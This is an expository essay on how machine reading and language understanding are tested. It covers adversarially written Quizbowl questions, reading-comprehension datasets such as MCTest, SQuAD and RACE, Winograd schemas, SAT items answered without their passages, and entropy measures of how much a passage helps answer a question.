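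For systems that get about half the questions right, 2,500 useful questions can detect a gap of roughly 2.3 percentage points, while detecting a one-point gap takes about 13,500. The approximation also implies that a test with a ρ of one quarter should need four times as many questions, or 10,000 rather than the published 15,000. The published figures are therefore best treated as rough estimates, though useless questions clearly make a test need many more questions.

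Boyd-Graber and Börschinger put Quizbowl's ρ at nearly 1, because each question offers several chances to separate the players. An expert and a beginner may both recognise *The Magic Flute* by the end, but the expert does so three sentences earlier. They infer this value from the format and do not measure it. Even if they are right, a test can rank contestants very reliably on something other than language, as a spelling bee does. The case for quizzes as language tests therefore needs evidence about why contestants fail.

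### Questions written to defeat machines

Quizbowl writers judge difficulty by what people tend to remember, and this can make their questions too easy for a machine. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) give the example of "martensite", a word that appears only in questions whose answer is steel. A program can learn that rule and ignore the rest of the question. So they asked experienced quiz writers for questions that machines would get wrong but people could still answer.

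As the writers typed, a program guessed the answer and highlighted the words that had led to its guess. One writer began a question about Brahms by saying that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown the composer some pieces. The program answered correctly at once, because Pohl's name is in the Wikipedia article on Brahms. The writer then described Pohl by his job, as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and added some details about the music, and the program guessed Chopin. Later the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" led the program to the right answer again, so the writer translated the title into German.

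In this way 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, a set now known as TrickMe. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 from a national high school championship. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the championship ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and they interrupted earlier on the new ones. Machines did far worse on the new questions. A neural network that the writers had never worked against scored 54.1% on complete ordinary questions and 32.4% on questions written to defeat a search program. Studio Ousia, the best Quizbowl system of the time, had beaten a team of experts by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions in 2017, but on the new questions it lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30.

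The researchers found that rare answers did not explain why the questions were hard, since the average answer had appeared in almost as many training questions as the answers in an ordinary test. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded familiar clues and 25% required several steps of reasoning (a question could count under more than one heading). For instance, one clue described a man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The models answered Martin Luther King, but the right answer was Abraham Lincoln. Such errors are failures to follow what a sentence says. However, 26% of the questions used clues that were new to the systems, so missing facts may also explain some of the difficulty.

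The advantage for humans did not last. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score that is positive when skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly. It gives less credit to questions on which human experts disagree and more to those that separate strong contestants from weak ones. Of the sets examined, TrickMe had the highest score for 2020, but by 2024 it had dropped to 0.13. Two other sets had fallen below zero, meaning that they favoured machines. The paper's own new set of 182 questions scored 0.31. One of these questions asks for the president of the country that the second letter in "BRICS" stands for. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered "Russia", naming the country instead of its president.

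*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) returned to the pyramid format with a new set of questions. GPT-4 could by then answer 80% of the TrickMe questions after 60% of the clues, so expert writers produced 243 harder ones, testing their drafts against an older model. On these, GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed below 50% accuracy until they had at least 90% of the clues. They did best when a clue contained a name closely linked to the answer, even an obscure one, such as a protein associated with telomeres. They had trouble when a clue described something without naming it, such as a piece of music by Ravel. One clue mentioned a writer's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker".

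Both models are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that writers can deliberately make questions demand more language understanding and inference, and that they have to keep doing so. Researchers still use the pyramid format, but for a different purpose. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses both GRACE and TrickMe to test how well a model's confidence tracks the evidence as clues accumulate.

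### Several skills from one set of questions

If quizzes measured only how many facts a contestant knows, people and machines with similar totals should find similar questions hard. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction. They turned ordinary Quizbowl questions into 3,042 items by giving only the first clue in one item, the first two in the next, and so on. They analysed more than 300,000 responses from 155 people and about 70 systems, including search programs, language models and combinations of the two. Most of the people had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers pooled the people into 20 artificial contestants of one to 15 members.

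Their method, CAIMIRA, builds on item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The simplest version has a single scale of ability, so it cannot represent one contestant who is better at history and another who is better at science. CAIMIRA gives every contestant five skill levels. It estimates how much each skill matters for a question, and how difficult the question is on each, from the question's text, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. A contestant is likely to be right if their levels exceed the difficulty on the skills that matter for that question. The researchers settled on five skills because adding more barely improved the predictions.

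The method produces the skills without names. To interpret them, the researchers looked at which topics and features of wording went with each:

- "Abductive recall" means working out what an indirect description refers to, often with no names to go on.
- "History and events" covers connections between people, places and events.
- "Scientific facts" covers specialist concepts.
- "Cultural records" covers well-known facts about who did what.
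- "Complex semantics" covers detailed, intricate sentences about popular subjects.

They also grouped the questions by pattern of difficulty. The hardest group, where abductive recall matters most, includes a question about the place that Homer said never has storms (Mount Olympus). The table compares accuracy on this group with accuracy on a medium-difficulty group about history and politics.

| Contestant | Hardest indirect clues | History and politics | All items |
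|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people pooled | 85.2% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Single person | 76.2% | 85.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.5% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 48.8% | 97.3% | 90.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 3 beat a single person overall but were about 27 points behind on the indirect clues, a gap that a count of right answers would not have shown. GPT-4o, a newer model, had caught up with the single person, though not with the pooled players. Gor and colleagues warn against calling such results superhuman, because the questions have been public since 2011 and may have been in the models' training data.

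### Obscure facts or difficult language

The main objection to this defence is that pyramidal order mostly ranks clues by how obscure their facts are. Somebody can understand every word of the first sentence about *The Magic Flute* and still not know which librettist sang in his own opera. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves describe the order as one in which "harder, more obscure information comes first". The neatest wordplay in their example is in the last clue, which they expect nearly everyone to get.

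Results from machines support the objection. Wallace and colleagues found that Studio Ousia did well in the first half of ordinary questions, where people struggle. People seldom memorise every song in an opera, but a program with the right text can easily recognise an obscure title. If the early clues were hard mainly because of their language, they should have been hard for the program too.

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found something similar with 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app in which players can also interrupt. GPT-4o got 95.0% right when it had the whole question and 44.2% when it had only the first quarter. The human average was 41.6%, though people answered under time pressure and could choose when to interrupt. With a quarter of the question, GPT-4o scored 47.0% if the answer had its own Wikipedia article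 and 26.3% if Wikipedia had no entry for it at all. The human figures were 41.9% and 40.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more than people's on how well documented the answer was, as one would expect if it relied mostly on stored facts.

But early clues are often hard even for people who can look up the facts. In *Cheater's Bowl* (He, Mao and Boyd-Graber, 2022), 31 trivia players could search Wikipedia while they answered. They saw at most the two hardest clues of each Quizbowl question, and the researchers had removed questions that an existing program could answer. If the players had lacked only a fact, searching should have solved most of the problem, yet just 56% of their 2,545 answers were right. One clue described a 15-year-old religious leader who spoke at an event where people expected the Houston Astrodome to levitate, and asked for his country of origin. A player had to find the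 event, then the speaker, Prem Rawat, and then conclude that the answer was India. Some failures must have been due to the four-minute limit or to poor searching, so the 44% error rate doesn't measure how hard the language was.

CAIMIRA only partly answers the objection. It shows that difficulty in Quizbowl has several dimensions and that indirect description is one of them. Gor and colleagues also found that questions tend to be harder when they have fewer clues and when they resemble the answer's Wikipedia page less. The second finding is ambiguous, because a clue may differ from the page either by using a fact too obscure to appear there or by expressing a familiar fact in unfamiliar words.

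The complex semantics skill seems the best candidate for pure language ability. Search programs easily find the right article for these questions, but many weaker models fail to produce the answer. However, Gor and colleagues report that having many facts stored in a model's parameters also helps. In the group of questions where this skill matters most, GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.5% and a single person scored 82.5%, though the person was probably no worse than the model at reading English sentences.

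The human results also cannot confirm that the pyramid works, because their marking assumed that it does. When a player answered correctly after the second clue, the researchers assumed that the player would also have been right after the third, and marked the later items correct. This is reasonable for a well-made Quizbowl question.

A cleaner experiment would use two clues for the same fact, one worded plainly and the other indirectly. A plain version of the first opera clue would state that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played Papageno at the premiere. A contestant who can answer that version but not the original knows the fact but has trouble with the description, while one who can answer neither probably doesn't know the fact. The rewritten Brahms clues come close to this design, but the writer also added information when changing the wording. Another way to separate knowledge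 of the facts from understanding of the wording is to give every contestant a text containing the necessary facts.

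## The case for testing with a passage

When a tester supplies the text, prior knowledge matters much less. Everyone starts with the same facts about a fire or an opera, so scores should differ only because some test-takers use those facts better. In the formula for quiz scores, *s* = *k* × *u*, the passage raises *k*, the share of questions for which a test-taker has the fact, to 1 for everybody. The score then equals *u*, which now covers finding the right sentence, connecting it with others and drawing conclusions, as well as parsing the question.

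The argument holds only if the answers really come from the passage. Suppose that a test-taker who fails to get an answer by reading falls back on memory, and that memory supplies it for a share *m* of the questions. If success in reading and success in remembering are independent, the score is

s = u + (1 − u) × m

A child who can answer three in five questions by reading, and none from memory, scores 60%. An adult who reads no better but remembers the answers to four in five, as a well-read American might with the Library of Congress story, would average 92%. Designers of passage-based tests have therefore worked hard to bring *m* close to zero.

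### From restaurant stories to school tests

Researchers were already testing programs this way in the 1970s. Wendy Lehnert, an AI researcher at Yale, called the ability to answer questions about a text the "strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension" in *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977). She had devised the question-answering methods for SAM, a program that read very short stories about eating out. In one story from her *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975), a hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip.

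SAM could answer that John ate lobster and paid the bill, although the story doesn't mention him eating or a bill. It inferred both from a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in a restaurant. SAM also used the script to work out the point of a question. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it replied that the hostess did. In the script a customer always gets a menu, but the person who brings it can vary, so SAM treated the question as being about who brought it. To answer "why" questions, SAM looked up the next goal in the script. For example, the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order.

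SAM therefore relied on stored knowledge too, though not the kind that trivia quizzes test. No passage can spell out everything people know about restaurants, and Lehnert points out that someone who has never seen a football game will not fully understand a story about one. Test-takers who read the same passage get the same particular facts, such as what John ordered, but they may differ in the general knowledge they need to understand them.

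SAM's answers are impressive, but answering questions about restaurant stories is not much of a test for a program that has a restaurant script. Reviewing Lehnert's 1978 book *The Process of Question Answering*, Lance Miller of IBM complained that it contained almost no performance data and no comparison with how people process questions.

Hirschman and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, avoided this problem in 1999 by using reading tests that others had written for schoolchildren. The tests came with answer keys and records of how well people do on them. A comparison with pupils is also easier to interpret than researchers' usual technical measures. Because schools test children at many levels, a program could start with easy passages and move on to harder ones.

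The team bought about 60 stories for developing their program, Deep Read, and about 60 more for the final test. The stories came from the same remedial material as the library story, with questions that began with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "why". Deep Read had to pick the sentence that best answered each question. It treated each sentence as an unordered set of words and chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

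The library story shows how crude this is. For "Who gave books to the new library?", the sentence about Jefferson's gift shares only the word "books" with the question. "The next year, they began to rebuild the library" shares "the", "to" and "library", so it scores three matches to the right sentence's one. The researchers then added simple language processing. Reducing words to their stems makes "gave" match "giving". A name finder labels Thomas Jefferson as a person, and a "who" question gets the same label, which adds another match. Finally, a filter moves sentences that mention no person down the list, which puts Jefferson's sentence ahead of the wrong one.

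Deep Read found the right sentence 30 to 40% of the time, depending on how many of these additions it used. Random picks would have been right 4 to 5% of the time, since an average story had 20 sentences. On "why" questions, Deep Read was right only about 20% of the time. Hirschman and colleagues explain that the answer to such a question is often a separate sentence that does not closely match the question's wording, and that finding it requires understanding how the parts of the text relate.

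These results support the case for reading tests, with one reservation. A program that understood almost nothing failed most of the questions, and it did worst on those that required seeing how one thing explains another. But it still got about a third of all the questions right by matching words, without using stored facts. Supplying a passage makes memory less useful but creates a new shortcut, because the answer is now somewhere in the text.

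Hirschman and colleagues expected that more linguistic and world knowledge would quickly bring a program up to primary-school level. Six years later, *Reading comprehension tests for computer-based understanding evaluation* (Wellner, Ferro and colleagues, 2005) described a MITRE system that translated stories into logic and reasoned about them. The system found the exact answer phrase nearly 35% of the time, or 45% with more lenient marking, even though parts of it were not yet automatic. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Deep Read, which had the easier task of picking a sentence, but primary-school level was still a long way off.

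### Keeping stored knowledge out

Deep Read's stories were about real things, so a system could have answered some questions from memory. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers built much larger tests, which differed in how they dealt with systems answering from stored facts or by matching words.

| Test | Source of the text | Form of the question | What the design excludes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
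| MCTest (2013) | Children's stories by paid online workers | Four answer options | Facts from reference works | Everyday knowledge, some word matching |
| CNN/Daily Mail (2015) | News articles | A summary sentence with a name missing | Knowledge about the people and places named | Guessing the most frequent name |
| SQuAD (2016) | Wikipedia paragraphs | A question to answer with words from the paragraph | Guessing from a short list of options | Stored facts, word matching |
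| RACE (2017) | English exams for Chinese pupils | Four answer options in the teacher's words | Copying an answer from the text | Stored facts, ruling out options |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | SQuAD's paragraphs | As in SQuAD, but some questions have no answer in the paragraph | Always picking the likeliest phrase | Stored facts, on the answerable questions |

*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) uses fiction because the answer to a question about an invented story is normally found only in the story. Its 660 stories use a vocabulary of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. In one, James the Turtle pulls all the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store, orders 15 bags of fries at a restaurant and goes home without paying. One question asks what James did after he ordered the fries. Somebody who had not read the story would probably choose "ate them", but the right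 answer is that he went home without paying. The other two options, going to the grocery store and deciding to be a better turtle, happen at other times in the story, so recognising an event from the story isn't enough to answer the question.

To prevent word matching, the researchers also required that at least two of the four questions about each story depend on more than one sentence, and that the wrong options include words from the story. This helped less than they had hoped. On the main set of 500 stories, a program that only compared words and measured the distances between them got 58% right, when guessing would give 25%, and it did only slightly worse on the questions that needed several sentences. MCTest also lacked the rising levels of difficulty that had attracted Hirschman and colleagues. The writers of the first 160 stories had aimed at particular school grades, but the results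 differed little from grade to grade.

In *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, Burges (2013) proposed a definition of what such tests are meant to measure. A machine comprehends a text if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, and if those speakers would agree that each reply answers the question and contains nothing irrelevant. Gardner and colleagues later adopted a similar rule, but Burges's definition also limits the questions to those that most native speakers can answer.

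Burges contrasted this aim with systems that rely on huge amounts of text instead of a model of meaning. When asked how many feet there are in a "lightyear", one such system, AskMSR, answered "Winnie the Pooh" through an association with the Disney character Buzz Lightyear. He regarded Watson's "Toronto" as a similar failure. Answering four multiple-choice questions about a turtle is far from answering "any question", and Burges saw MCTest as a beginning. If it proved too easy, a larger vocabulary, non-fiction passages or a varying number of correct options could make it harder.

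With 2,640 questions, MCTest was also too small to train the neural networks that researchers were starting to use. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) produced about a million questions automatically. The websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail* printed bullet-point summaries beside their articles, and a program turned each point into a question by removing a name. The researchers realised that a machine could fill many of the gaps without the article, just as anyone familiar with the *Daily Mail* can complete the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X".

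They therefore replaced every name with a code and reshuffled the codes each time they gave a machine the article. One article is about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, who had hit a BBC producer, Oisin Tymon. In the coded version, "ent212" has allegedly struck a producer, and the question asks which producer will not press charges. A machine may still recognise the story, but it has to answer "ent193", and only the text connects that code with the producer. The machine must link "the ent381 producer" in one sentence with "producer ent193" in the next.

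Hermann and colleagues concluded that performance on their questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability". The codes do exclude nearly all knowledge about particular people and places, but that does not guarantee that the questions test comprehension. Choosing the name that occurs most often in a CNN article gives the right answer 30.5% of the time. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) found in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that simple systems could come close to what they believed was the highest achievable score. The codes also prevent readers from using background knowledge as they normally would. A person who knows that Clarkson presented *Top Gear* follows the original article more easily, and few people would count that as cheating.

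SQuAD kept ordinary text, at the risk that a machine could answer some questions without the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues took its paragraphs from 536 articles, sampled from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia, so many of the subjects will also appear in other text a machine has been trained on. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is gravity. The researchers focused on discouraging word matching. They told the question writers to use their own words, and the website blocked copying from the paragraph. In a sample of 192 questions, 64% differed in sentence structure from the sentence with the answer, but only about 14% required the reader to combine sentences or work out what a word such as "they" referred to.

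Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang point out in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that because SQuAD's answers were always in the paragraph, a system only had to select the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the text supported them. For SQuAD 2.0, they added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain a plausible answer. For example, a paragraph on conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A system that looks for the nearest name of a law will give the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the correct response is to decline to answer.

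The researchers examined 100 of the new questions and found several ways of making them unanswerable. Of these questions, 21 replaced a name, number or date with another, 20 used a word with the opposite meaning, and nine added or removed a negation. Seven were answerable after all.

SQuAD 2.0 is also the only one of these tests that can penalise a machine for using outside knowledge. One paragraph reports that a team led by Schuenemann concluded in 2011 that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. The question is who discovered *Y. pestis*. "Schuenemann" is wrong because the team only identified the bacterium as the cause. "Yersin" is correct, but it also scores zero because the paragraph does not contain the answer. On questions that the paragraph does answer, however, a remembered answer earns full marks if it matches the text.

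*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) returned to school tests, as Hirschman and colleagues had done, but on a much larger scale. It contains 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, with middle-school and high-school exams as separate levels of difficulty. Teachers wrote the answer options in their own words, so the questions could ask for a passage's main idea or the writer's attitude. Paid readers judged that 59.2% of a sample of RACE questions required reasoning, which Lai and colleagues compare with an earlier estimate of 20.5% for SQuAD. The English is simpler than in a newspaper or Wikipedia because the exams are for foreign learners.

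One RACE passage shows what a good reading question can test. In an English village, Alice Brown looks at the envelope of a letter from her fiancé and hands it back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her. She then tells him that the letter is empty, and that she has already learned from signs on the envelope that her fiancé is well and has found work. The question is why she handed the letter back. One option is that she had no money. This is what she told the mailman, so word matching would select it. The right answer is that she already knew the message. To choose it, a reader has to use what Alice says later to revise her earlier explanation, which can't be done by looking up facts in an encyclopedia.

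But the gentleman is the postal reformer Rowland Hill, and another question on the same passage is who had the idea of using stamps. A stamp collector can answer that without reading the passage, and both questions count equally towards the score.

### Three rivals to the reading passage

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern also wanted something better than quizzes but doubted that ordinary reading tests were the answer. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), they reduced the passage to a single sentence, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and asked what is too big, the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, which differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. It is named after Terry Winograd,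 who had published an early example.

The main advantage of a Winograd schema over a longer passage is that changing one word changes the answer. A test-taker who always chooses the thing mentioned first, or the one nearest the pronoun, will get one of the two versions wrong. Levesque and colleagues also argued that the test was "Google-proof", because "big" and "small" appear in much the same contexts and statistics about them would not help. The test-taker has to know how objects fit into containers. A Winograd schema therefore still requires stored knowledge, but it is the everyday kind that SAM had in its script rather than the kind needed for a quiz.

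Good schemas are difficult to write. Levesque and colleagues reject one in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". A machine could work out what "they" refers to without the rest of the sentence, because only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. Burges saw the need for expert writers as a drawback, since ordinary online workers could write MCTest stories in large numbers.

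According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge scored 57.1% in 2018. In 2019, a version of the language model RoBERTa with extra training reached 90.1%, about as good as people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including two of the people who had proposed the challenge, declared that machines had beaten it.

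*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* attributes the high scores to weaknesses in the test that machines could exploit without human-level intelligence. That may be right, but the scores alone do not prove it, since a model might also have learned from text how trophies and suitcases behave. Levesque and colleagues predicted that access to a great deal of text would not help much, and that prediction failed. They had assumed that the answers were not on the web, but the original collection has since been available online.

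In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) proposed school science and mathematics exams instead. They worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was developing a program called Aristo to take such exams. They thought Winograd schemas and MCTest were too artificial. They also thought the schemas were so uniform that one trick might solve them all. Real exams contain many kinds of question, which makes a single trick less likely to work, and they get harder from one school year to the next.

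Some of their examples do require more than a stored fact. One asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. "Sand" often occurs near "surface" and "grass" near "race", which misleads a program that relies on such associations. To answer correctly, a program must combine two facts: skates need a smooth surface, and blacktop is smooth. Two arithmetic problems both use the word "lost", but one requires addition and the other subtraction. A team that won five games and lost three has played eight, and a boy who had eight balloons and lost two has six left.

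Ernest Davis, one of the proposers of the Winograd challenge, objected that exams for people leave out whatever people find too obvious to ask, such as whether you can fold a watermelon. Clark and Etzioni replied that exam questions often require this kind of knowledge indirectly, such as knowing that a pupil who feels smooth objects in a bag without looking can identify their shape but not their colour.

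But science exams have a more basic problem as a replacement for quizzes, because most of the questions come without a text that contains the facts. "Which part of a plant produces the seeds?" is a trivia question with four options. Clark and Etzioni acknowledge that retrieval works well on questions like this, and they consider the mixture of easy and hard questions an advantage because it allows gradual progress. But the mixture is a disadvantage for measuring language understanding, since a middling score is as ambiguous as it is on a quiz.

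In 2016 Aristo averaged 75% on fourth-grade, 63% on eighth-grade and 41% on twelfth-grade questions. These figures cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and Clark and Etzioni said that no system came close to passing a complete fourth-grade exam. Three years later the Allen Institute announced that Aristo had scored above 90% on eighth-grade questions of the same limited type.

Paritosh and Marcus (2016) published the third proposal, *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. They complained that existing tests cover only a small part of what people take from a story, and that test makers seldom explain why they chose some questions over others. They wanted a test to include everything people would expect others to learn or infer from a text, film or podcast. To collect questions for it, they designed a three-person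 game.

A reader and a judge have seen the story, but a guesser has not. In each round, either the reader or the guesser asks a question, and both answer it. The judge sees the two answers without names and tries to tell which came from the reader. Then everybody sees the question and answers, so the guesser gradually learns what the story is about. The game ends when the judge can no longer tell the two apart, because the list of questions and answers has become about as informative as the story. Paritosh and Marcus illustrate the game with a six-word story, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." Asked what is for sale, the reader says shoes and the guesser says jewelry.

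In this game people have to think of revealing questions as well as answer them. *AQUA*, a paper on a story-reading program, had already argued, contrary to Lehnert's approach, that asking questions is central to understanding. Another way to get broad coverage is to decide in advance what a reader should grasp. The company Elemental Cognition later did this, and its paper *Our new position paper how should machine reading comprehension be measured* criticised the habit of simply looking for harder questions.

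Paritosh and Marcus presented their game as a starting point that still needed building and testing. Its most useful feature may be the guesser, who shows how well a person can answer without the text. The reader gains nothing from a question that the guesser can answer from general knowledge, so the game would tend to eliminate questions like the one about who thought of postage stamps. RACE and SQuAD 2.0 appeared after this proposal, but neither dataset's team used a guesser to remove questions that people could answer without the passage.

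## Whether reading questions can be answered without reading

Since at least the 1970s, exam researchers have given people reading tests without the passages, leaving them to guess. Sceptics about passage-based tests use the results to argue that a good score need not come from reading. They add that test-takers with the passage can often answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. If most of a test's questions can be answered without the passage or by word matching, supplying a passage does not isolate comprehension.

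### The SAT without its passages

The best-known experiments of this kind used five-option reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In two experiments with 197 college students, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues found that students scored well above chance without the passages (*Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, 1990). Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the questions that were hard in the ordinary exam tended to be hard without the passages. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading score depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

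FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), compiled by an advocacy group critical of the exam, gives figures from a follow-up in 1994. Without passages, students got 36% of the questions right on the old SAT and 43% on a new version, when blind guessing would give 20%. Some of those right answers must have been luck. If *p* is the score without the passage and *c* the score from blind guessing, a standard correction estimates the share *m* that people can really answer without reading:

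m = (p − c) / (1 − c)

This gives 20% for the old SAT and about 29% for the new one. The correction is rough, because somebody who can rule out two of the five options is not guessing blindly.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked verbally able pupils at eight secondary schools how they answered the questions without the passages. The pupils mostly looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. For example, if one question asks why the author admires a painter's late work and the next asks about the author's attitude to that work, a pupil can infer from the first question that the answer to the second is "admiring".

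Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of the Educational Testing Service, which developed the SAT, defended the test in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They tried to predict each question's difficulty from 46 features of the passage and 19 of the question. The passage features explained a large part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. If students had been ignoring the passages, a harder passage would not have made its questions harder.

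This is good evidence that students use the passages, but not that they understand them. Sorrells and Britton report in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* that Freedle and Kostin included features measuring the overlap between passage and question, such as words that an answer option shares with the text. Such overlap would also matter to a student who was only matching words.

In a second defence, *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), Freedle and Kostin argued that the passage-free results are partly an artefact. People guess better when a set contains more questions, because each question gives away something about the others. Freedle and Kostin also argued that people look for a common theme either way, so scores with and without the passage should correlate. They concluded that the SAT reading test is "probably" valid.

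A 1991 experiment counts against the first of these arguments. Katz and two colleagues shuffled the questions so that students could not easily use one to answer another. According to FairTest, these students did not do significantly worse than those given the usual order, and both groups beat chance. Poorly chosen wrong options may be a bigger problem. Sorrells and Britton cite a later study in which students without the passage preferred the right answer to the wrong ones on more than 60% of the questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* classed more than 60% of the questions on the new exam as flawed.

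The benefit of having the passage is harder to estimate. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 pupils who had no passages with 10,000 who took the exam normally. The gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions, which is small given that the passage is supposed to contain the answer. Most of the 350 recommended reading the passages. They were unusually good with language, so the comparison understates how much the passages help.

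Both sides can be right, because students normally read the passages, but their scores also reflect how well they handle the questions and answer options. This may hardly affect how people rank, since those who read well also seem to handle test questions well, but a machine that is good at one may not be good at the other.

### Machines that see only half of the test

By 2018 researchers had published many reading tests for machines without reporting how well a system could do without the passage or the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked this for five of the tests. They made one version of each test in which random words, including the possible answers, replaced the passage, and another in which the passage stayed but came with a random question. They then trained existing systems on both versions.

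SQuAD and the CNN questions were among the five. In the Children's Book Test, a system gets 20 sentences from a story and must fill in a word missing from the 21st. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies another article about the same events.

| Test | Question only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 50.6% | 40.8% | 74.9% |
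| Who-did-What | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| CNN | 25.6% | 38.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 4.0% | 14.8% | 79.1% |

On Who-did-What, a system that was not given the question scored within 15 points of one that was. An older system correctly filled in 55.7% of the missing verbs in the Children's Book Test without the story and 52.5% with it. The rest of a sentence is often enough to suggest its verb, so adding the story made the system less accurate.

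The fifth test, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks with tiny stories generated from templates. On one task, a system given only the questions reached 91% accuracy, compared with 93% when it also had the stories. On 14 of the 20 tasks, a system given only the stories scored above 50%.

The CNN and SQuAD questions were much harder to answer without reading the passage. Kaushik and Lipton think CNN may differ from Who-did-What because its articles replace names with codes, while Who-did-What keeps the real names. SQuAD, which they called "unusually carefully-designed", requires the answer to be a stretch of text from the paragraph, so a system without the paragraph has little basis for an answer.

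That verdict holds for the systems of the time. The system Kaushik and Lipton tested on SQuAD had learned the task from SQuAD itself and had learned few facts about the world. A score without the passage depends on the facts the system has already learned, so the same test can pass the control in 2018 and fail it a few years later. Kaushik and Lipton also suspected that researchers had an incentive to omit such controls, because a paper that introduces a test may be easier to publish without unflattering results.

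### Measuring how much a question gives away

An exam writer cannot tell from averages which questions to throw out. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022), Liusie, Raina and Gales therefore proposed two measures for individual questions, intended as a tool for people who write reading exams. They work at Cambridge University, with support from its exam organisation.

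They trained one version of the language model ELECTRA on questions, options and passages, and another on questions and options alone. Both versions give every option a probability. One of their example questions asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. The passage says she is Emma, but a model can still rule out David without reading it.

The first measure expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of options. It starts from the entropy *H* of the probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

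H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log<sub>2</sub> P(y)

Here *Y* is the predicted answer, and the sum runs over all the options *y*. The effective number of options, which the paper also calls the expected number of options, is

N(Y) = 2<sup>H(Y)</sup>

If the model gives all four options equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits and the effective number of options is 4. If it gives David zero probability and the other three equal probability, the effective number is 3. If it gives one option a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 bits and the others contribute 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits each. The entropy is then 1.36 bits and the effective number is about 2.6, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing at random between two or three options.

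The second measure, the contextual mutual information, estimates how much the passage reduces the uncertainty. With *Q* for the question, {*O*} for the options and *C* for the passage, it is

I(Y; C | Q, {O}) = H(Y | Q, {O}) − H(Y | Q, {O}, C)

If the passage raises the probability of one option to 0.97 and leaves 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits, so the passage has contributed about 1.1 bits of information. If the model had started with no preference, the same passage would have contributed about 1.8 bits. The passage should contribute a lot of information in a good reading question.

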